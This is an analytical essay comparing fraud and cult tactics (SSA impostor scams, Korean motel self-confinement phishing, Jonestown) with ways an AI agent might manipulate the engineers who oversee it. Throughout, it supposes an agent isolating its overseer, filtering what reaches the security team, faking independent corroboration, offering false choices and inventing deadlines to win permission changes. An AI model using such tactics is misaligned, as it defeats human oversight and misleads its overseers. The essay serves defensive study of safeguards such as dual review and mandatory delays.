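# Isolation and manufactured urgency as tactics an AI might use against its overseers

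## The two tactics and the three safeguards

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene to reduce the risks of using it. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Because oversight depends on human judgement, an AI system that cannot get past a check by technical means might do so by persuading the person responsible for the check.

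Fraudsters and coercive groups have long used two tactics that an AI might also use against its overseers. They isolate their targets from people who might correct them, and they manufacture urgency so that no correction arrives in time.

### An engineer and a permission request

Suppose an engineer at a software company supervises an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own. While repairing the company's payment system, the agent asks the engineer to approve an edit to the file that lists what the agent may do, saying it needs to change the live database to finish. The engineer can approve, refuse or ask questions. An overseer is anyone, like this engineer, with the authority to approve, check, correct or stop what an AI system does. The persuader is whoever is trying to win the target's consent. In this case it is the agent, but in other settings it is a fraudster or the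 leader of a group.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (which an exhausted or drunk overseer lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. Isolation and urgency don't take away the engineer's power to intervene, because the persuader wants the engineer's approval. Isolation limits what the engineer can find out, while urgency wears down self-control and leaves less time to find things out.

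*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines "overseer" more strictly. It excludes anyone who clicks "approve" without genuine judgement, and anyone within the routine chain of approvals, which would exclude the engineer. The wider sense is more useful for studying persuasion, because the approver is the person a persuader has to win over. But the paper's point about empty approval still applies. An engineer whom the agent has isolated and rushed is not very different from someone who clicks without looking, though the engineer may sincerely believe they reviewed the request.

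### Isolation and false corroboration

An outside check is information or advice from a source a persuader does not control. The persuader can prevent such checks in three ways.

The crudest way to isolate someone is to stop their contact with other people altogether. *The Psychology of Scams*, a study by the British consumer group Which?, based on 20 interviews with victims of bank-transfer fraud, describes a student, Aliyah, who took a call from a man posing as her bank. He told her the matter was sensitive and that nobody else should be in the room, so she asked her sister to leave. An AI agent could similarly ask an engineer to keep a discussion in a private thread because it touches on a security flaw.

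The persuader can also let contact continue but control what is communicated. Suppose the engineer wants the security team's opinion, and the agent drafts the question and summarises the reply. The engineer feels reassured by having consulted someone, but the agent chose what to ask the security team and which parts of the reply to pass on.

The last form of isolation leaves the people and the channel in place but undermines trust. *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, distinguishes epistemic bubbles, whose members do not hear outside voices, from echo chambers, whose members hear them but have learned to distrust them. Exposure to outsiders can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber if the leader has predicted what outsiders will say. An agent might remark that the security team calls every request of a certain type dangerous. When the team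 then does so, its warning has lost its force and the agent's prediction has proved correct. Nguyen compares the way echo chambers create distrust to the standard account of how cults isolate their members, but notes that some scholars of religion reject that account.

Google DeepMind researchers looked for related behaviour in an AI model in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026). They tracked eight manipulative cues, including maligning other people and making a person doubt their surroundings. Conversations with either of these two cues were more likely to end with a change of belief, while appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change. These correlations were exploratory and not corrected for the number of comparisons, so they justify taking distrust seriously as a tactic, but little more.

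A persuader can also supply false corroboration, which is confirmation that seems independent but comes from the persuader. The fraudster who called Aliyah told her to look up her branch's telephone number on the bank's website and compare it with the number on her screen. She did so, as a careful person would, and the two matched because he had faked the one on her screen.

Nguyen explains the error with an example from Wittgenstein, in which someone who reads several copies of the same newspaper learns nothing from the second. Nguyen adds that agreement between people who rely on a common source sometimes has value, since scientists outside climatology have good reasons to trust climatologists. The engineer needs to know whether any of the people or tools confirming the agent's claim would have disagreed if it were false. A test report, a ticket, a second AI's review and a colleague's approval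 count as one confirmation rather than four if the agent wrote the report and the ticket, and the second AI and the colleague relied on them.

### Manufactured and real urgency

Manufactured urgency is a deadline or emergency that the persuader invents or exaggerates so that the target acts before checking. In the interviews that Which? commissioned, it was the most common way fraudsters got people to pay, and they usually created it with a scarce offer or a threatened loss. False urgency is also one of the eight cues on the list that Akbulut and colleagues used.

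Overseers face real urgency too, so a blanket rule against haste is impractical. A failing payment system loses money every minute, and a slow approval in a hospital or power station could lead to deaths. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advises organisations that require two approvals for an action to consider the risk of waiting for both when public safety needs an immediate response. It also describes an override for situations such as a threat to life. The organisation decides beforehand who may use the override and under what conditions, and the system records each use.

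With an emergency exception like this, an agent that cannot get around a waiting period may only need to convince the engineer that the case is an emergency. Half-true claims are difficult to handle, because the outage may be real even if changing the permissions would do nothing to end it or would help just as much tomorrow. The engineer therefore has to establish whether there is an emergency and, separately, whether this particular action has to happen now, preferably using instruments the agent cannot write to.

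### Why the tactics work together

For the engineer to be corrected, someone else has to notice the problem and have time to point it out. Suppose that in an eight-hour day the engineer would normally talk to four colleagues, any of whom might spot the problem. If the agent steers the engineer away from three of them, one chance of correction remains. If it instead sets a two-hour deadline, the engineer will on average talk to one colleague before deciding. If it does both, the engineer has only a one-in-four chance of talking to the remaining colleague in time. Because the two effects multiply, the agent can remove most chances of correction with partial isolation and a moderately tight deadline.

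The two tactics also make up for each other's weaknesses. Isolation is hard to keep up for long. One woman in the Which? interviews had been in an online romance for some weeks when her brother heard of it and wrote to the man, who promptly vanished with £4,000 of her money. With a deadline, the isolation only has to last an afternoon. A deadline by itself can fail after one phone call to somebody who knows it is false, and isolation prevents that call. Urgency also provides an excuse for isolation, because the AI can claim there is no time to bring in the security team.

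Another interviewee, Ruth, got a call on a Saturday from a man posing as her bank's fraud department. He said he had booked her an appointment at her branch for Monday, which comforted her because she could raise any doubts there. But he had timed the outside check he promised to come after the payment. By Monday she had transferred £9,000, and the branch had no record of an appointment.

### Three safeguards

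*5 Emotional States Criminals Exploit to Perpetrate Fraud*, a guide from AARP, the American organisation for older people, advises readers to pause and consult someone they trust. This is sensible, but the target must remember it just when the persuader is working hardest to prevent that. An institution can turn the advice into rules that apply whether or not the overseer feels any doubt.

Multi-person review requires two or more people to approve an action. It mainly guards against isolation, because persuading the engineer alone is no longer enough. NIST calls the two-person version dual authorization, recommends it against insider threats, and suggests that organisations rotate the duty to make collusion harder. But an AI may persuade two honest reviewers of the same false account, and rotation does little to prevent that. The second reviewer needs another way to learn the facts.

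Mandatory delay is a waiting period, imposed before an action takes effect, that the person being persuaded cannot waive. It is meant to defeat manufactured urgency. The ban on waiving it matters most, because a persuader can coach the target to click past an optional pause. Ruth's bank showed her a fraud warning before she paid, but her caller talked her past it as he had the other payment screens, by telling her what would appear next and what to press.

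A consultation channel is a standing way for a target or overseer to ask someone outside the conversation for advice. It works against isolation, especially when the persuader controls the channel used for the conversation, because it was set up beforehand and not by the persuader. Evidence from fraud hints at its value. *How Scammers Use Emotions to Persuade*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, reports that many of the people who resisted callers posing as the US Social Security Administration either knew the agency would never make such a call or had discussed the situation. However, a hurried person may never use the consultation channel, and a person who has learned to distrust whoever answers it may ignore the reply.

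A delay gives an overseer time but no one else to consult. If an engineer must wait a day but talks only to the agent, the wait just gives the agent another day to argue. A consultation channel provides another person but no extra time, so there is a plausible case for using both.

### A fraud victim and an overseer compared

Much of what researchers know about these tactics comes from studies of fraud, which resembles oversight in several ways. The bank customer and the engineer can each do something that the persuader cannot do without them. Both decide largely on information that the persuader provides, and both are often busy. Many of the victims in the Which? study were tired or distracted when the fraudster reached them. Software reviewers are short of attention because, as Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, AI has made code easy to produce without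 making it equally easy to review.

Some differences favour the overseer. The engineer works inside an institution that can require a second approval or a waiting period, which a victim's family cannot. Gaube and colleagues argue for several layers of oversight, so that developers and compliance officers monitor over longer periods what the frontline overseer sees case by case. Consulting a colleague is also part of the engineer's job, while several fraud victims kept quiet for fear of looking foolish. The company can also log every message the agent sends, which is a large advantage over an unrecorded phone call, provided that someone reads the log before the action takes effect or that the action can be reversed.

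Other differences favour the AI. A gang of telephone fraudsters needs a person for each call, whereas one AI system can address many reviewers at once and tailor its account to each. When those reviewers compare notes and agree, they produce false corroboration without the AI having to lie again. An AI agent that has done good work for months also starts with trust that a stranger on the telephone would have to build.

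The agent may also write what the second reviewer reads. This is already common in software, where AI agents submit pull requests (proposed changes to code) with descriptions they wrote themselves. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, call these descriptions the primary channel for communicating changes to human reviewers. They found that 406 of 23,247 pull requests (1.7%) had descriptions that clearly did not match the code. In a hand-checked set of partial and full mismatches, the most common fault was claiming changes that had not been made. Projects accepted 28.3% of the 406, compared with 80.0% of the rest. The scoring method was rough and missed nearly half of the true mismatches in a hand-labelled sample.

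These figures give no evidence of an intention to mislead, and *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally match the changes they describe. The weakness is that a second reviewer who relies only on the description has the same source as the first. There may not even be a second human reviewer. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which many AI-written pull requests received no review and automated agents did a substantial share of the reviewing on the others.

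*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) proposes that AI companies treat manipulation of their staff as a separate risk in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Case reports show how a persuader combines the tactics, but they are poor evidence of how often the tactics succeed. Everyone in the Which? study had lost money. Other people presumably received similar calls and hung up, and without data on them we can't tell whether urgency distinguished those who paid from those who didn't. Surveys that include people who resisted partly fill this gap, though they depend on memory and on people's own explanations of what they did.

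In a laboratory, researchers can establish cause by imposing a deadline or providing an ally at random, but the stakes are small and the setting is artificial. Experiments with AI persuaders share these limits and can also deprive participants of an outside check. Akbulut and colleagues studied 10,101 participants and found at least one manipulative cue in 8.8% of the model's replies on public policy when it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. They also forbade participants to leave the browser window, so that nobody could look up the charities the researchers had invented. The results therefore describe people without an outside check and provide little evidence of how much one would have helped.

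Incidents involving AI systems show that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it is, and the results of staged tests depend heavily on what the testers set up. Field studies of delays and second approvers involve real stakes, but their subjects are mostly customers moving their own money. Organisations also often change other things when they introduce a safeguard, which makes its effect harder to measure. Researchers can use a theoretical model to calculate how much protection a second reviewer adds if, say, four-fifths of what that reviewer knows comes from the AI, but not to find out the true share.

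## Case reports from fraud and coercive groups

In the spring of 2019, Americans complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, about government impostors more than about any other kind of fraud. Many of these impostors claimed to work for the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays public pensions and issues the number most American institutions use to identify people. In *Mixed Methods Analysis of Consumer Fraud Reports*, DeLiema and Witt (2021) used 600 complaints filed online from 2018 to 2020 to work out how the calls went. They chose 450 complaints from people who had lost money and 150 from people who had not, so the sample doesn't show how often the callers succeeded.

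### The Social Security impostor scam

The scam usually starts with a recorded message claiming that the government is about to suspend the target's Social Security number because of criminal activity. Anyone who presses 1 reaches a live caller, who accuses them of drug trafficking or money laundering and says the government will freeze their bank accounts. Just over half of the complaints (312) mentioned a threat of arrest.

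When the target denies everything, the caller becomes friendly, saying he believes them and wants to help clear their name. Some callers then offer a choice between hiring a criminal lawyer to fight the case in court and settling it over the phone through "Alternative Dispute Resolution". One complainant "agreed to take the second option". The caller had invented both options and did not offer hanging up as a third. An AI agent could similarly ask its supervising engineer which of two versions of a permission change they prefer, without offering the option of rejecting it.

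The caller then sets a deadline, saying that unless the target acts fast, the police will arrest them and they will lose access to their accounts, often for nine years. The caller also keeps the target busy with one instruction after another. One person wrote, "He was very smooth and always in my ear." This second kind of pressure needs no stated deadline, and it may be more relevant to oversight. An agent that sends an engineer forty small requests in an afternoon leaves little time to think about any of them, even if it never says that one is urgent.

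The caller also demands secrecy, warning that if the target tells anyone, the "real" criminals may hurt their family or the government may freeze their assets. To enforce this, callers have said it is illegal to hang up, mute the call or put it on speaker. Staying on the line keeps the target from calling anyone else on that phone and presumably lets the caller overhear conversations with people nearby.

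Callers could not isolate their targets completely, because the targets had to withdraw cash from a bank and buy gift cards, usually in busy shops. So callers coached them on what to tell bank tellers and shop staff. One told a woman to say the cards were for her children, so that she would reveal nothing useful to a cashier who might have helped her.

Many complainants wrote that when they pushed back, someone posing as a local police officer called them or joined the existing call, and told them to follow the SSA official's orders or face immediate arrest. Some complainants thought the officer was the same man they had already been speaking to. Another noticed only afterwards that three supposed officials from different agencies had the same accent. The callers provided this false corroboration just when the target would otherwise have looked for an outside check. When one sceptic wanted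 proof, they told the person to search for the number on the screen. The search led to the SSA's real website because they had faked the number, as Aliyah's caller did.

An AI system could easily produce a second "officer" by having another copy of itself write to the engineer, posing as an independent security reviewer. The engineer's best defence is to choose whom to ask and how to reach them. Unrequested confirmation that arrives shortly after the engineer has doubts deserves very little weight.

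The caller finishes by promising that an official will come the next morning to return the money. By then the gift cards are empty.

### Who interrupted the scam, and how late

Many complainants described someone who stopped them. DeLiema and Witt sorted those who intervened into shop and bank staff, police, friends and relatives, Social Security Administration employees, and financial companies. They did not count how often each group succeeded, but their account suggests that help often came late.

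Relatives tended to hear about the scam only after it had gone on for hours. People who had driven from shop to shop with the caller on the line eventually broke down and told someone. One called her sister, who recognised the scam from the news. The isolation failed, but only after the caller had collected some money.

According to the complaints, police officers and SSA employees gave the right answer every time a complainant asked them. Few targets asked while still under the caller's influence. One phoned the police on a landline while the scammer was still talking on the other phone. Some drove to a police station and handed the phone to an officer, and one flagged down a patrol car. These people needed enough doubt to contact the police and a way to do so without going through the caller.

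Shops had the most chances to help, but most complaints described no intervention by staff, even when the target had visited six or more shops and spent $1,000 on gift cards in each. When staff did step in, the target had usually already bought cards elsewhere, and fraudsters could empty a card within minutes of its sale. In *Testimony of Marti DeLiema, PhD*, DeLiema (2022) told a US government council on elder abuse that managers need to make clear to clerks and tellers that refusing a suspicious transaction is reasonable. A junior reviewer asked to hold up an AI agent's work while colleagues wait for it could benefit from the same assurance.

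A manager at a Safeway supermarket did much better. She asked a customer why she needed six more gift cards, and the customer gave the answer the caller had supplied about her children. The manager then asked whether somebody had told her to say that, and the customer pointed at her phone and nodded. The second question revealed the fraud, and the customer could answer it without the caller hearing. A second reviewer of an AI agent's request could ask the engineer similar questions, such as who wrote the explanation and whether the engineer had personally checked any of it.

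Banks often raised concerns and then let the payment go ahead. One teller "knew something was wrong" with a $1,500 withdrawal but handed over the cash. The bank called to warn the customer only after the money had gone into Bitcoin. When a bank discouraged a wire transfer, some callers switched to gift cards.

Barry Heitin, a retired lawyer whose case Moore describes in *Stopping Advance-Payment Scams in Advance* (2025), lost $740,000 to people who posed as officials protecting his savings. His financial adviser doubted the withdrawal requests, so the scammers had him move the money to another brokerage that would ask fewer questions. His bank and a gold dealer also voiced concern, but neither blocked the payments. Moore also describes Charlotte Cowles, a financial-advice columnist, who handed over $50,000 in a shoebox less than 12 hours after the scammers first called. They had persuaded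 her not to tell her husband.

Heitin's case points to a weakness in any review system that lets an agent choose its reviewer. An agent refused by a careful engineer could rephrase its request and take it to someone less careful. Multi-person review offers some protection only if later reviewers are told about the refusal.

### Evidence from 209,344 complaints

DeLiema and Witt also analysed 209,344 complaints about the scam from the same three years, of which 4.2% reported a loss. They used a statistical model to see which features of a complaint, including the person's age and the number of emotional words in their account, were associated with losing money.

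The finding most relevant to manufactured urgency concerns words that the software classed as "anticipation", such as "immediately", "time" and "worry". Each additional such word was associated with 49% higher odds of a reported loss, after adjusting for the length of the account. This fits the idea that hurrying people works, but it is weak evidence. People who hung up on the recorded message had no deadline to write about, so victims' complaints would contain more of these words even if the deadlines had made no difference. The software also ignored context, and complainants wrote their accounts after they knew whether they had lost money.

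DeLiema and Witt's results for fear conflict, which is a good reason for caution. In the 600 complaints they read themselves, 94% of the 63 people who used words such as "scared" or "panicked" had lost money, compared with 75% of the whole sample. In the large analysis, which used software, fear words were associated with slightly lower odds of a loss. DeLiema and Witt suggest that overlap between the software's lists of fear words and anger words may have hidden the effect.

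The model contained no measure of secrecy or isolation. The closest evidence is how losses varied with age. People in their seventies had 30% lower odds of reporting a loss than people in their thirties, but those who did lose money lost about 40% more. Victims in their eighties and older lost 93% more. DeLiema and Witt offer two explanations: older people have more money to take, or they are more isolated, so the scam runs longer before anyone notices. The complaints did not record how long each scam lasted, so the researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

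All of this describes people who complained, who are unrepresentative of those targeted. DeLiema and Witt cite an estimate that only 4.8% of fraud victims report to the FTC or to the Better Business Bureaus, a network of consumer organisations. People who ignore a scam call have even less reason to report it, so the true share of targets who pay is probably well below 4.2%. Surveys of people who were targeted are a better guide to how many resist.

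### Self-confinement in South Korea

American callers kept their targets on the phone while the targets moved about among other people. Some fraudsters in South Korea have gone further and persuaded victims to isolate themselves. *Fed-up Koreans band together to fight voice phishing scourge*, by Shin, Lee and Woo, reported that Baek Eui-hyung, who headed the National Police Agency's telephone-fraud department, was already warning in 2024 that scammers made victims take calls in isolated places. In what Koreans call "self-confinement", the caller tells the victim to check into a motel alone.

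On 1 August 2025 a woman in her twenties in Jeonbuk province got a call about a credit card she had not ordered. As The Asia Business Daily recounts in *"Self-Confinement" at Motel with 50 Million Won* (2025), the fraudsters passed her from a fake call centre to fake prosecutors and then to fake officials of the Financial Supervisory Service, South Korea's financial regulator. They said her account was involved in a crime and threatened to arrest her unless she cooperated. They told her to stay alone in a motel for "asset verification". She stayed four days and took out a loan to help assemble 50 million won (roughly $36,000) in cash. Police who had traced a malicious app on her phone reached her just before she handed over the money.

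Much like the American scam, this one follows a threat with an apparent favour. Financial News explains in *Impersonating Institutions Voice Phishing* (2025) that fraudsters present the motel as a kind of probation that spares the victim detention. A victim who believes this has reason to be grateful for the isolation and to enforce it themselves, so no gang member needs to stand guard.

*He Even Took Leave to Go to the Motel* (Jeong, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who took annual leave in October 2026 to stay in a motel in Seoul, where he spent three days writing 45 pages of apology letters to a fake prosecutor. He had already sent 31 million won and taken out a further loan when police found him and persuaded him to stop, which saved another 42 million won. The leave might have given him time to reconsider, but it also kept him away from colleagues who would otherwise have noticed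 his absence.

Several gangs have run this fraud on a large scale. The newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported in *54 Arrested from Vietnam-Based Phishing Ring* (October 2026) that police had arrested 54 members of a gang based in Ho Chi Minh City. The gang took 8.1 billion won from 110 people and used self-confinement as one of its methods. In *"Just Go to a Motel"*, Oh (2026) describes another gang that moved from South-East Asia to Kazakhstan to escape the police and took about 5.8 billion won from about 100 people.

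The national totals cover every fraud in which the caller posed as an official, whether or not the victim moved into a motel, so they are not counts of self-confinement. Financial News gives police figures of 9,079 cases and 675.3 billion won in losses for January to August 2025, with losses up from 252.8 billion won in the same months of 2024. More than half of the victims were in their twenties and thirties. Cases have since fallen in at least some places. The Asia Business Daily's *"Hang Up on Suspicious Calls"* (2026) reports that police in Incheon recorded 252 voice-phishing cases of all kinds in the first four months of 2026, down from 449 a year earlier, and credited crackdowns on the gangs.

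Motel owners are well placed to interrupt the fraud because the victim has to check in with one of them. At about 4 p.m. on 21 July 2025, a public servant in their twenties took a call at work from a man posing as a prosecutor, who told them to buy a new phone, check into the nearest motel and send the balance of all their accounts. By 4:50 the motel's owner was on the phone to police in the city of Gunpo. The guest had come alone, looked anxious, carried two phones and asked to borrow a clip to change a SIM card. The owner suspected a fraud but couldn't tell whether the guest was a victim or a gang member. Police arrived in time to prevent any transfer.

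The owner knew whom to call because the police had already given every motel in the city a leaflet with warning signs and a direct number (The Asia Business Daily, *Gunpo Police Shares Direct Line with Lodging Businesses in Advance*, 2025). This consultation channel let a bystander get help for a victim who never asked for it. The equivalent in a company might be a number that anyone can call if they see an engineer behaving oddly, for example if the engineer has stopped answering messages and is approving requests late at night.

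### Hijacked phones and distrusted rescuers

Hanging up and calling the official number, the usual advice for checking a suspicious call, can make things worse if the phone has been hijacked. Korean fraudsters get victims to install a malicious app, often through a link in a message, that diverts their calls. *A Society Where Voice Phishing Victims Hide* (The Asia Business Daily, 2024) describes how victims who call the police reach the fraudster instead. Because they took a sensible precaution, they come away more convinced that the original caller was genuine.

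A malicious app can also send a phone's user to fake websites. In June 2026 an 80-year-old resident of Goyang used a phone to look up the Supreme Prosecutors' Office and found their own name listed there with a case number. The app had opened the gang's copy of the site. The resident and their spouse then gathered their life savings of 1.5 billion won into one account, ready to send. According to *Elderly Couple Saved from 1.5 Billion Won Voice Phishing Scam* (Yoo, 2026), police found the couple by monitoring phones that had visited malicious sites, and froze the account before they sent the money. The police unit had approached more than 400 potential victims since February.

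These cases are probably the closest parallel to an AI agent with wide access to a company's systems. An agent that can edit the dashboard, the ticket system and the chat tool is in much the same position as the app on the Goyang resident's phone. If an engineer checks the dashboard to confirm an outage, the agent may have written what it shows. Telling engineers to verify more will not solve this unless they can check through a channel the agent can't control, like the landline the American complainant used to call the police.

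The Korean police had an independent source because they traced the apps from outside the phone, but they still had to persuade the victims. The couple in Goyang at first distrusted the officers. In August 2024, a woman who was about to hand over 30 million won she had saved for her wedding did not believe the police until her family joined the conversation. In November 2026, police in Seoul worked with four other stations to track down three victims who either refused to believe they had been deceived or would not open the door. The officers kept trying and prevented losses of about 150 million won, according to *Victims Who Would Not Open the Door to Police* (Seoul Shinmun, November 2026).

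The persuader is partly responsible for this distrust. Bae (2026), in *What the scammer said with a smile "Push harder"*, describes a bank employee who called a customer in his seventies about a malicious app on his phone. The customer said he had been warned not to talk to the bank, and he suspected the bank instead. In an investment fraud, a man in his sixties insisted to his branch, with a police officer present, that his investment was genuine. The scammer had been messaging him that he didn't owe the bank a detailed explanation and could take a harder line.

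In another of Bae's cases, the victim distrusted his bank and was able to switch off its safeguard. The bank stopped a man's suspicious transfers in July 2024, then lifted the restriction when he phoned to ask, and did so again after a second alert the same day. By the next day the bank knew that the receiving account belonged to fraudsters and told him so, but he suspected that the bank employee was the scammer. The employee ended the call by telling him, in effect, to do as he wished, and his losses grew from 406 million won to more than 1.5 billion. A court later held the bank 30% liable, and both sides appealed. The bank had correct information and could have acted on it, but it left the decision to a man the fraudsters had already deceived.

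Victims do not always show such resistance to outside contact. In *Upbit Warns Against 'Self-Confinement Type' Voice Phishing Scams* (2025), the Asia Business Daily reports two cases in which the cryptocurrency exchange Upbit contacted customers who had isolated themselves in lodgings on a caller's instructions. One realised what was happening when an Upbit consultant described similar frauds, and cancelled a withdrawal of 40 million won. The other had been in isolation for two days when Upbit stopped a withdrawal of 74 million won. Upbit supplied these examples as part of a publicity campaign, so they are weak evidence of how often such contact works.

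### Lifton on control of communication

Coercive groups may control a person for years, far longer than the hours or days a telephone fraud lasts. The best-known account of how they do it is *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), by the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. In Hong Kong, he interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people who had been through political "re-education" in Communist China, many of the Westerners in prison. Lifton described eight features of such environments and considered the control of human communication, which he called milieu control, the most basic.

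In Lifton's account of milieu control, the group controls what a person sees, hears, reads and writes, and whom they can talk to. Over time this also affects what Lifton called the person's communication with himself. People ordinarily test what they hear by comparing it with information from elsewhere and by thinking it over in private. A prisoner who must confess his doubts to cellmates every day and hears nothing from outside can do neither, and he may stop forming doubts at all.

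Lifton thought the control was never complete. Outside information could still get in and disturb it, and few of the Westerners he studied remained converts for long after their release. His sample was small and consisted of people who had left China and were willing to talk, so it may understate how well the methods worked on those who stayed. Scholars of religion have objected to extending the theory from prisons to religious groups that people join freely.

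Very little of this applies directly to an engineer who goes home in the evening. But Lifton's second level suggests that an engineer who thinks through every problem with an AI agent, and lets it summarise the arguments on each side, may do little private testing of what it says despite having plenty of colleagues. A rule about outside contact would miss this.

### Jonestown

The Peoples Temple was an American church whose leader, Jim Jones, moved most of its active members to a farming settlement in Guyana in 1977. On 18 November 1978, more than 900 people died there, most of them from cyanide. About a third of the dead were children. Jones had used isolation and manufactured urgency together for more than a year.

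Jonestown stood in the Guyanese jungle, some 150 miles from the capital, Georgetown. Residents could not simply leave, because the Temple held their passports and armed guards watched the settlement. Temple staff read and censored letters, and the leadership controlled the radio, which was the quickest link with the outside world. Jones supplied the news himself over loudspeakers. Deborah Layton, a member of the Temple's inner circle who escaped in May 1978, swore in an affidavit the next month that he spoke for an average of six hours a day. He told residents that racists, the CIA and hostile relatives were plotting to destroy them. When relatives in California organised and demanded access to their families, their campaign seemed to confirm what he had said. Jonestown is a severe example of what Nguyen calls an echo chamber.

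The emergencies began in earnest in September 1977, when a Guyanese court issued an order against Jones in a custody dispute over a small boy. Jones told residents that they were under siege by an army, which did not exist, and for about six days they stood guard with farm tools and other weapons. After that he repeatedly declared emergencies that the Temple called "white nights". According to Layton's affidavit, sirens woke the whole settlement, armed members went from cabin to cabin to make sure everyone had got up, and Jones announced that mercenaries were in the jungle.

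Layton swore in her affidavit that on one white night, Jones said the situation was hopeless and told everyone, including the children, to line up and drink a red liquid that he said was poison. They drank it, and when it should have killed them, he told them it had been a test of loyalty. Survivors disagree about how many white nights there were, and most did not include such a rehearsal. Still, Layton described the danger in detail five months before the deaths. She had been able to leave because the Temple had posted her to Georgetown, where she could reach the US embassy.

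The rehearsals may have trained people to obey, but some residents may have drunk because they expected another test, and others because refusing had become dangerous. Repeated false alarms could also have left people too exhausted to argue. Whatever the reason, the alarms made it harder to recognise that the final emergency was different.

US consular officers visited Jonestown several times and spoke in private to residents whose families were worried, and none of those residents asked to leave. Yet when Congressman Leo Ryan arrived in November 1978 with journalists and relatives, one resident slipped a reporter a note asking for help, and about fifteen members left with Ryan the next day. It is hard to know why the earlier visits failed. The Temple usually knew that the consuls were coming and could prepare, and residents who had been through Jones's loyalty tests had some reason to wonder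 whether a friendly stranger's question was another test. An outsider who takes silence in a private interview to mean consent may therefore be mistaken.

Temple gunmen killed Ryan and four others at a nearby airstrip. Jones called everyone together at the settlement, and a tape the FBI later catalogued as Q042 recorded much of the meeting. Jones argues that soldiers will come and harm the children, so there is no time left. Christine Miller, a resident, asks whether it is too late to escape to the Soviet Union, which the Temple had discussed for months, and says that the babies deserve to live. Jones replies that it is too late, and other members shout her down. Nobody on the tape takes her side, though the recording has gaps and may omit other objections.

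Historians still debate to what extent the deaths at Jonestown were suicides. The children could not consent, armed guards surrounded the adults, and some victims may have been injected by force. Rebecca Moore, a scholar of religion who lost two sisters there, emphasises in *Understanding Jonestown and Peoples Temple* (2009) that many members were committed to the community's ideals and were not simply captives of a manipulator. Because force and conviction also played a part, no one can say how much isolation and urgency contributed.

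Jonestown's "white nights", its repeated emergency drills, carry over to AI oversight better than its physical isolation in the jungle does. If an agent declares an emergency every week and the engineer waives the normal review each time, skipping review becomes routine, and the engineer has no particular reason to stop at the request that matters. This is an argument for reviewing each emergency exception after the pressure has passed, to check whether there was an emergency.

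### What the cases share and what they cannot show

Nearly all of these victims still spoke to outsiders, including cashiers, tellers, motel owners, police officers and consuls. But their persuaders had already given them a story to tell or a reason to distrust the other person. Interventions seem to have worked best when the outsider knew something the persuader had not accounted for or could act without the victim's agreement. The Safeway manager, for example, was familiar with coached answers, and the police were able to freeze the couple's account without their consent.

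That pattern may partly reflect how the cases came to light. Korean police have an interest in publicising rescues, and newspapers don't report the cases in which a motel owner noticed nothing. The American complaints include many losses but few calls that ended after ten seconds. Jonestown is famous because it ended in disaster, while other isolated communities with alarming leaders have broken up quietly. Failed attempts are less likely to be recorded in all three bodies of evidence, just as the Which? interviews left out people who hung up.

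None of these cases isolates the effect of one tactic. The same caller threatened arrest, impersonated an official, set a deadline and demanded secrecy, so nobody knows how many of the victims would have paid without the deadline or with a relative in the room. Nearly all the victims also made the decisive choice alone, whereas frauds on companies have sometimes deceived several employees in turn. A company that uses AI agents could keep a better record than the police or the FTC can by logging which of the agents' requests its engineers approved, questioned or refused.

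## Surveys and follow-ups of people who were targeted

To measure how often people turn down scams, researchers need to know how many people encountered one. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Personal Fraud* estimates that 13.2 million of the country's 20.4 million people aged 15 and over encountered a scam in 2021–22. Only about 4% of them (552,000 people) responded, according to the bureau's figures in Information Age's *Australians smarten up to scams*. The bureau counts even clicking on a link as a response.

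Without data on the whole population, people can badly misjudge how common fraud is. Consumers surveyed for the FINRA Foundation's *Confident You Can Detect Financial Fraud* (2026) estimated that nearly half of adults lose money to financial fraud each year. When Gallup surveyed 5,173 US adults in early 2026, only 6% said they had personally fallen for a scam in 2025, as Ash reports in *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (2026).

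Fraud can thrive even when only 6% of people fall for a scam each year. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) reports that 41% of Americans hear from a scammer every day. Someone who gets one attempt a day and has a 6% chance of falling for a scam in a year falls for roughly one attempt in 6,000. That is enough for fraudsters because each attempt costs them little. Sending messages also takes an AI agent little effort, so a company whose engineers reject nearly every misleading request still needs to know how many they receive.

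### The "Exposed to Scams" survey

The most informative survey on isolation and urgency is *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019), which questioned 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau's Scam Tracker website. Nearly half (47%) hung up, deleted the email or threw away the letter without engaging with the fraudster. Another 30% engaged but lost nothing, and 23% engaged and lost money.

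Nearly half of these people escaped by not engaging with the scammer. An engineer who supervises an AI agent can't do that, because answering its requests is part of the job. The engineer is better compared with the 53% who engaged, of whom about 43% lost money. Even that comparison is rough, since people who engage with a scam are probably more trusting than the average software reviewer.

The odds of engaging and of losing money also depended heavily on the type of scam. Of the people who reported contact from a bogus tax collector, 15% engaged and 3% lost money, or about one in five of those who engaged. Of those who reported an online purchase scam, 84% engaged and 47% lost money, or more than half of those who engaged. The tax figures come from 200 reports, so only about six people paid. Even so, a request that looks like ordinary business seems more likely to succeed than a threat from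 a stranger, and most of an AI agent's requests look like ordinary business.

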